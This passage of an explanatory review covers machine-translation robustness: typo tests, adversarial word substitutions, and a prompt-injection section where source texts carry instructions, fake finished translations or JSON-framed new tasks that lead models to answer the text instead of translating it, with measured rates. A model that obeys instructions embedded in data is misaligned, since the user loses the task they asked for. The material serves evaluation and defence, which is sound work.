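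They also tested errors that people had made, using social media posts with hand-cleaned versions. These posts have no reference translations, so they used CometKiwi (QE below). If x_c is the clean post, y_c its translation and y_n the translation of the noisy post, the loss is

$$\Delta QE = QE(x_c, y_c) - QE(x_c, y_n)$$

Both terms use the clean post because it expresses what the writer meant. For English–German, OPUS lost 6.5 points, NLLB lost 2.7, Tower lost 1.7 and GPT-3.5 lost 1.2. The ranking is the same as for artificial typos, but the gaps are much smaller because only about 7 per cent of the words in the English posts needed correcting.

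Correcting the spelling before translation helped OPUS, the weakest system, most. When at least half the words had typos, a neural spelling corrector raised its English–French score by more than 40 points, a far larger gain than Google's spell checker achieved in Belinkov and Bisk's test. The corrector slightly lowered GPT-3.5's score, presumably because GPT-3.5 could already translate most of the misspelled words and the corrector sometimes replaced them with the wrong word.

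GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these figures show a change since 2017 but don't describe current models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that typos still lower the scores of newer models in every family tested, with the largest losses on reasoning tasks.

### Why random typos don't predict the effect of a search

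A test with random typos measures the average damage, but an attacker needs only one change that works. If a single typo ruins a translation one time in a hundred, the system will look robust in a random test. But an attacker who can try 200 different typos has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, if the outcomes are independent. They probably aren't, since some sentences are easier to translate than others, so the true figure would be lower, though still far above 1 per cent.

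On older character-based systems, Ebrahimi and colleagues needed far fewer edits to remove a chosen word from a translation when they used the gradient to choose the edits than when they edited at random. Peters and Martins did not run a comparable search on their newer systems.

A search can also substitute one valid word for another, which leaves no spelling error for the system to correct. A model can recover "pourquoi" from "puorquoi" because the misspelling is not a word. But "interrogez" is a correct French word, and a model that changed it back to the original would be translating a different sentence. Robustness to typos is therefore weak evidence of robustness to word substitutions.

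### Answering the source text instead of translating it

If the source text contains a question or an instruction, a language model may respond to it instead of translating it, which a dedicated translation system normally can't do. This failure is a form of prompt injection, in which text supplied as data changes the task the model performs.

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested whether models asked to translate a question could be made to answer it instead. They used 817 factual questions in English and their machine translations into German, French, Romanian and Russian. In the adversarial version, a sentence before each question told the model to answer it and not to translate. They tested six model families, including GPT-3, InstructGPT and Llama 2.

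BLEU is a poor way to detect when a model answers a question instead of translating it. In one example, the reference translation is "What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive?" A good translation that uses "films" and "offensiveness" scores 23, while the answer "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive" scores 39. Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore counted how many outputs ended in a question mark.

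| Translation direction | Plain question | Question with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 90% | 63% |
| English to German | 73% | 49% |
| French to English | 93% | 73% |
| English to French | 74% | 55% |

Even without an added instruction, about a quarter of the outputs for English questions didn't end in a question mark. Not all of these were answers, since the count treats any irrelevant output as a failure. It also treats a repeated question as a success, and Llama 2 often just repeated the English question when it wasn't given an example translation.

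Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that English text disrupts the models' translation more because the models are strongest in English. The averages cover slightly different sets of models, though, because the T5 and FLAN-T5 families were tested only on translation from English. Larger models weren't reliably safer. With the added instruction, the accuracy of GPT-3 and InstructGPT in translating from English into German and French peaked at a middle size and then fell sharply, although two later models of the largest size did better.

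In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) extended the test to the systems and language pairs of that year's WMT competition. Besides the direct instruction, they used source texts that imitate a completed translation followed by a new task. Some versions added an example of the new task, and some used the JSON data format. They used GPT-4o mini to classify each output as a translation, an answer or something else.

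| Source text | General models: translated | General models: answered | Translation-tuned models: translated | Translation-tuned models: answered | Online services: translated | Online services: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 92% | 6% | 93% | 6% | 91% | 7% |
| Direct instruction | 48% | 46% | 65% | 26% | 76% | 14% |
| New task | 44% | 39% | 52% | 31% | 49% | 32% |
| New task with example | 36% | 36% | 52% | 27% | 51% | 28% |
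| New task in JSON | 67% | 13% | 76% | 10% | 78% | 6% |
| New task with example in JSON | 47% | 22% | 76% | 10% | 77% | 6% |

When questions came with a direct instruction, general-purpose models answered almost half of them instead of translating them, even though the prompts included four example translations. Tuning a model for translation reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

The absolute rates are less certain than the comparison. The judge marked 6 or 7 per cent of plain questions as answered in every group, including one made up largely of dedicated translators. Dedicated translators rarely answer questions, so much of that share may be the judge's error. For the same group, the figure was 22 per cent with a direct instruction. Some of the group's systems have unknown designs and could be language models, but the judge may also have mistaken poor translations for answers.

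Miceli-Barone and Sun conclude that the JSON versions mostly confuse the systems into producing irrelevant text, but the judge's labels don't support this well. Across all systems, the judge labelled 62 per cent of outputs as translations for a new task in JSON, compared with 41 per cent for the same task in ordinary text. BLEU did fall, but the references keep the JSON field names in English, so a system that translated the names would lose points for following a different convention.

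The effect of English was also less clear than in the first study. In Czech–Ukrainian and Japanese–Chinese translation, general-purpose models answered less often when the direct instruction was in English than when it was in the source language. The online services did worse with English in several tests, often producing output in the wrong language.

### Why similarity to an original sentence doesn't matter here

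This test doesn't need a similarity filter because, unlike TransFool's, it doesn't depend on the original reference translation. Adding an instruction to a question changes its meaning, so a strict filter should reject the result, but the result is a new source text with its own correct translation. A human translator who found "answer this question" in a letter would translate the words without answering the question.

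The test only has to establish whether the output translates the input. Miceli-Barone and Sun had GPT-4o translate the complete altered texts to produce new references, which avoids outdated references but makes them depend on another model. The source text must also make clear what the user wants translated. The versions that imitate a finished task contain some text already in the target language, and using these references means assuming that a system should copy it.

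### Searched changes on current models

No published study seems to combine a search for meaning-preserving changes to the source text, a current prompted language model as the translator, and people checking that the meaning is preserved, though some recent work comes close.

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* tests current models, but its searched changes don't preserve meaning. The search uses Sentinel's difficulty estimate and never queries a translation system. It minimises

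$$D(t) + 20\,\mathcal{L}_{CoLA}(t) + 50\,\mathcal{L}_{cos}(t)$$

where D is Sentinel's score for the text t (lower means harder) and the second term is a grammar classifier's penalty. The third term is one minus a cosine similarity, which looks like a constraint on meaning. However, it compares each candidate with the average of the other candidates in the search, not with the original sentence. The whole group can therefore drift away together.

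One version of the method, Direct, replaces one to three whole words. The other, TwoPhase, first makes the text harder to translate without requiring real words, then changes it again to lower its perplexity. TwoPhase turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today". As with prompt injection, the reference translation of the original sentence no longer applies, so the study scores each translation against the new source text.

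The following xCOMET scores are averages over translation from English into Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Spanish.

| System | Original | Paraphrase | Direct | TwoPhase | Random common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| TranslateGemma | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

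Replacing words at random lowered the scores more than either search did, which shows that a low score is easy to obtain from text that makes little sense. Such text may affect the metric as well as the translation. The result doesn't show that searching is useless, because the searches also try to keep the text fluent.

The paraphrases come closest to preserving meaning. They lowered Gemini's score by about 0.03 and NLLB's by about 0.09, which suggests that the newer systems cope better with ordinary rewording. But the paraphrasing model, DIPPER, wasn't designed to find wording that would cause errors, and nobody rated whether its sentences kept their meaning.

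The study's human ratings of translation quality cover only NLLB's output, so people haven't confirmed the damage to Gemini or DeepSeek. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating fell from 3.8 for the original texts to 3.4 for TwoPhase, with overlapping confidence intervals. The raters also scored the grammar of the TwoPhase texts at 2.4, compared with 4.0 for the originals. The average perplexity was almost identical (68.5 and 69.3), but it was useless as a check on fluency because the attack had optimised it.

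*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* tries to preserve meaning by replacing words with synonyms. It attacks GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only as classifiers. With one attempt per text, these attacks succeeded 32 to 51 per cent of the time. It also attacks commercial translation services, but gives no information about the models they use.

The attack checks meaning only by measuring similarity with an encoder, Sentence-T5. It changes one word at a time and stops when the label predicted by its own substitute model changes or when similarity falls to 0.94 or below. Crossing that threshold ends the search, but the attack keeps the sentence that crossed it. In the translation tests, average similarity was only 0.86 to 0.88.

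Success rates from older systems can't be assumed to apply to current language models, which may handle unusual wording better but may also fail in new ways, such as answering a question instead of translating it. An old figure may not hold even for the same service. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked Google Translate with TransFool, 67.8 per cent of the English–French translations lost more than half their BLEU score, which implies an average loss of at least 34 per cent per sentence. The 2025 comparison in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* reports a loss of 21 per cent for the same attack, service and language pair. The test sentences differed, and the settings and method of averaging may have too, so the gap doesn't prove that Google Translate became more robust.
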